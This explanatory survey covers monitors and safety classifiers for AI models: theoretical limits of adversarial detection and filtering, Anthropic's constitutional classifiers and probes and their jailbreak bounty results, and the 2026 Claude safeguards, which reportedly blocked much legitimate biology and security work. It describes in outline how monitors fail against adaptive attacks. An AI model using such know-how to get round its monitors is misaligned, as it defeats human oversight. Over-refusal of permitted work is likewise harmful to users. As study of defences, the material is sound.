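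Suppose an attacker can move an input by a distance of at most ε. A monitored network is robust on an input x if it gives the correct output for x without raising the alarm and, for every other input within ε of x, either gives the correct output or raises the alarm. A monitor that always raises the alarm fails the first condition.

Tramèr shows how to turn any such system into a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at distance ε/2:

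1. Run the monitored network. If there is no alarm, use its answer.
2. If there is an alarm, search all inputs within ε/2 for one that the monitor accepts, and use the network's answer to that input.

In a simplified example, inputs are points on a line, a photograph of a cat is at 0, and ε is 8. An attacker moves the photograph to 4, and the monitor raises the alarm. The classifier then searches from 0 to 8 for an accepted input. It must find one, because the range includes the original photograph, which the monitor accepts. Every accepted input in this range lies within 8 of the original, so the network must label it "cat", and the classifier gives the right answer whichever one it finds.

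A similar construction in the opposite direction turns a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a monitored network that is robust at ε. Detection and classification are therefore equally hard, apart from a factor of two in distance and the computing time for the search. That search would take far too long for a real network, but it needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does.

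He uses the theorem to check whether published results are plausible. The reported results for 12 of 14 detectors implied a classifier much better than the best one known. For one of the 12, the Mahalanobis detector, they implied a classifier that stays right on at least 81% of images at a distance where the best known classifier managed 59%. Most of the 14 studies had tested only fixed attacks, so it is more likely that the detector was weaker than it looked than that its designers had made an unnoticed breakthrough in classification.

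Mathematically proven robustness results agree closely with the theorem. One classifier was provably robust on 39% of images when each pixel could change by up to 4 brightness levels out of 255, and a detector was provably robust on 37% when each pixel could change by up to 8.

The theorem requires a true measure of distance, so it does not apply to a sticker on a road sign, because a sticker's size is usually measured by the number of pixels it covers. The theorem also does not establish whether much more computation could make classifiers more robust. If it could, the implausible results would be less suspicious.

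### Bounding both kinds of mistake on arbitrary inputs

Goldwasser and colleagues remove the limit on distance, so their attacker can choose any inputs. The attacker also knows the training data, the network and the monitor's algorithm, but the monitor receives a whole batch of unlabelled inputs before it decides which to reject. It can therefore treat 300 copies of an input as suspicious, even though a single copy might look normal.

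Their algorithm, Rejectron, starts with a rule h that fits the labelled training examples. It then does the following:

1. Look for another candidate rule that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the batch. Count only inputs that the monitor has not yet rejected.
2. If there is one, reject every input on which the two rules disagree, and return to step 1.
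3. If there is none, accept the remaining inputs and use h to answer them.

The method assumes that the true rule is one of the candidates. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the batch, the true rule would pass the test in step 1, and the algorithm would have kept running. With 1,000 inputs and ε at 2%, at most 20 errors can remain, so the algorithm must reject an error that appears 300 times.

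Unlike El-Yaniv and Wiener's method, Rejectron ignores disagreements between rules that affect only a few inputs in the batch. It also never rejects a training example, so it rarely rejects new inputs from the same source.

With n training examples and n inputs in the batch, both the share of errors and the share of ordinary inputs rejected are at most

ε* = √((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ)

Here δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and d, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the set of candidate rules is. If d is 10 and δ is 1%, ε* is about 17% with 10,000 examples and 2% with a million. For a large neural network, d is so high that the bound is useless with realistic amounts of data.

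The limit on rejections prevents an attacker from using the monitor to shut out all other users. If an attacker replaces 30% of a batch, the monitor may reject all the replaced inputs, but its false alarms on the untouched inputs amount to at most ε* of the batch.

This protection depends on strong assumptions, including that the correct answers follow the same rule in training and in use. If even the best candidate rule is wrong on a share η of inputs, no method can guarantee errors and rejections much below √η, which is roughly 10% when η is 1%. The monitor also needs time to collect a batch of inputs. A website could check uploaded images once a day and remove some afterwards, but a car cannot wait for more images before it brakes.

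Goldwasser and colleagues also warn that the monitor can reject some groups of people more often than others. For example, it may reject dark-skinned faces much more often if the training data contain few of them.

### Filters that are weaker than the model

Harmful requests to a language model don't have to resemble any particular ordinary request, so companies often put a separate filter in front of the model. This monitor reads each prompt and rejects the dangerous ones. Ball, Gluch and colleagues prove in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026) that such a filter cannot always work if it runs much faster than the model. They first released the work as *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025).

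The filter in their theorem must accept ordinary prompts with high probability, so it cannot reject everything, and it has no access to the model's internal values. Under these conditions, there are models and harmful prompts for which no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from ordinary ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are coded messages that nobody can read without a certain amount of computing, which the model has time to do but the filter does not.

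This is a worst-case result. Ball and colleagues construct a model for the proof and don't show that every commercial model has the same weakness. They reply that an outside filter ought to work with any model. But the theorem gives no rate of missed requests, so a filter that uses less computing than the model could still stop most harmful requests in practice. The theorem also doesn't rule out a filter that uses as much computing as the model.

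A second theorem covers filters that read the model's answer. Such a filter can fail even if it has more computing time than the model, but only if the harm is hard to recognise, as in a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to the model's internals. The theorem does not apply to monitors that read internal values, but this does not prove that such monitors work.

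### Training samples from written rules

The AI company Anthropic uses classifiers of this kind to guard its Claude language models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how they are built from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden subjects. For chemical weapons, the permitted subjects include high-school chemistry and common medications, and the forbidden ones include acquiring restricted chemicals.

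A language model uses the list to write training samples, with many requests and answers for each subject. Other programs translate and reword these samples and add known kinds of jailbreak. Two classifiers, also language models, then learn from the samples, one to check the user's prompt and the other to check the answer. The answer classifier updates its score after every piece of text and stops the answer once the score passes a threshold.

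This design lies between a safety specification and a learned monitor. People can read the rules, and they can cover a new danger by changing the list and retraining the classifiers. But the classifiers generalise from samples instead of applying the rules directly, so they can misjudge a request that the list clearly permits.

Like the always-alarm monitor, the first prototype gave up much availability for safety. Around 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break it, for rewards of up to $15,000. None found a single method that produced answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so it was far too strict to use.

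One report at first seemed to succeed on all ten questions. The classifier had raised the alarm correctly, but a software bug let up to 128 more pieces of text through before the answer stopped.

Sharma and colleagues then improved the training, with many more examples of harmless subjects, and adjusted the thresholds. With roughly the same subjects as the prototype, the refusal rate fell to about 1.7%. They tested a version for chemical weapons in more detail:

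| Measure | Without classifiers | With classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts blocked | 14% | 95% |
| Additional refusals in ordinary traffic | – | 0.38 percentage points |
| Additional computing | – | 23.7% |

The 95% figure comes from attempts that software had assembled in advance, including kinds absent from the training samples. People had not spent thousands of hours attacking this version, so the figure may be too high for determined attackers. The increase in refusals amounts to about 19 of 5,000 conversations. It was larger for questions about chemistry. Because harmful requests are rare, most refusals in ordinary traffic are probably false alarms, even if the classifiers are accurate.

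### Cheaper monitors that read internal values

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the internal values a language model already computes for each piece of text, so it adds almost no computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a probe as the first of two stages. The probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier, which reads the request and the answer together. The system then uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to refuse.

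A false alarm from the probe leads only to some extra computing, so its threshold can be strict. The researchers also average the probe's score over neighbouring pieces of text, because otherwise a single odd word could stop a long, harmless answer.

They compared this system with three earlier designs. The table counts an attack as serious if it produced sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions:

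| System | Computing, relative to the first | Serious attacks found | Refusals per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 730 |
| One classifier for both together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 380 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 360 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 500 |

The saving in computing is large and clear. The table shows that refusals also fell by about a third, from 0.073% with the older design to 0.05% with the last system, measured in the same way. The paper also compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% of 2025, but that comparison is less fair.

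The evidence on safety is weaker because it rests on few successful attacks. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce an expected 3.7 serious attacks, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The attackers' questions and rewards also changed between tests. In about 1,700 hours, nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions against the last system. Experts outside the reward programme found such methods against the third system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

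The probe and the classifier work well together partly because they make different mistakes. Their scores on jailbreak attempts were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. In Littlewood and Rushby's terms, the covariance between their failures is probably lower, though an attacker can still look for inputs that defeat both.

Google DeepMind uses probes in its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best probes were about as accurate as a full language model used as the monitor, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The error rate fell further when the probe handled the clear cases and a language model handled the uncertain 8%, although the margins of error were wide.

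Long prompts caused particular trouble. A probe that averages its score over the whole prompt can miss a short harmful passage in a long document, while another common design raised too many false alarms. Taking the highest score instead of an average worked better. But Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of attackers who adapt to the monitor. Probes use little enough compute to check every request, but they have not solved the problem of adaptive attacks, which also defeated earlier detectors.

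### Refusal, a weaker model or vetted access

A language model can safely refuse at any moment, but the user then gets no help. Anthropic chose a milder fallback for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the system passes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and copying the model's abilities to a less capable model. This was initially Claude Opus 4.8, but by August Opus 5 had replaced it for biology requests. At launch, Anthropic said these safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions and acknowledged that some of the requests that triggered them were harmless.

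Under Chow's rule, a milder fallback can lead to more alarms. Suppose a refusal has a loss of 1 and helping an attacker has a loss of 10,000, so that the limit on the probability of harm is 0.01%. If an alarm instead sends the request to a weaker model that can answer most harmless requests well, the loss from an alarm might fall to 0.1 and the limit to 0.001%. The monitor should then raise an alarm on more requests, including many that are almost certainly harmless. This works well for someone with a simple question, but not for a researcher who needs the stronger model.

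Vetted access changes the probability that a request is malicious, rather than the consequences of a wrong decision. A security tester with a contract and a criminal can send the same request, and a monitor that receives only the text cannot distinguish them. Checking who the user is supplies the missing information, so Anthropic offers a second version, Mythos, to approved people and organisations. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the two versions are the same network with different safeguards. Any difference in how they respond to a biologist is therefore due to the safeguards.

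### The cost to biologists and security workers

Fable 5 initially blocked almost all biology questions. In his review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the range of affected questions "sometimes comically" broad. Anthropic had expected many false alarms. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months, and that misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

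Over several weeks, the company rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier, then announced the update in August. In its own tests, the update reduced the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. People could ask about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork with far fewer interruptions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

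An average over all users can hide this kind of loss. If biologists made up 1% of sessions and the monitor interrupted all of those sessions, the overall interruption rate would rise by only one percentage point. The 85% reduction also does not show what share of a working biologist's requests still trigger the alarm.

Security workers face the same problem. Anthropic sorts their requests into four groups:

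| Group | Examples | What the classifier is meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water supplies | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, developing working exploits | Block until better access controls exist |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure programming, installing updates, analysing logs | Allow, with some false alarms |

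Much of the second group is everyday work for security professionals, so blocking it is a deliberate choice rather than a classifier error. The blocked requests in the third and fourth groups form what Anthropic calls a safety margin. Requests pass only if they look very clearly safe, so a dangerous one is less likely to get through.

A more capable model can need a wider margin, because a missed request could do more damage. Anthropic widened the margin for Fable 5.1 in September for this reason, although it also began letting all users search source code for security flaws. Improvements to the classifier partly made up for the wider margin. Fable 5.1's safeguards raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but they were still more likely to trigger than those of the less capable Opus 5.
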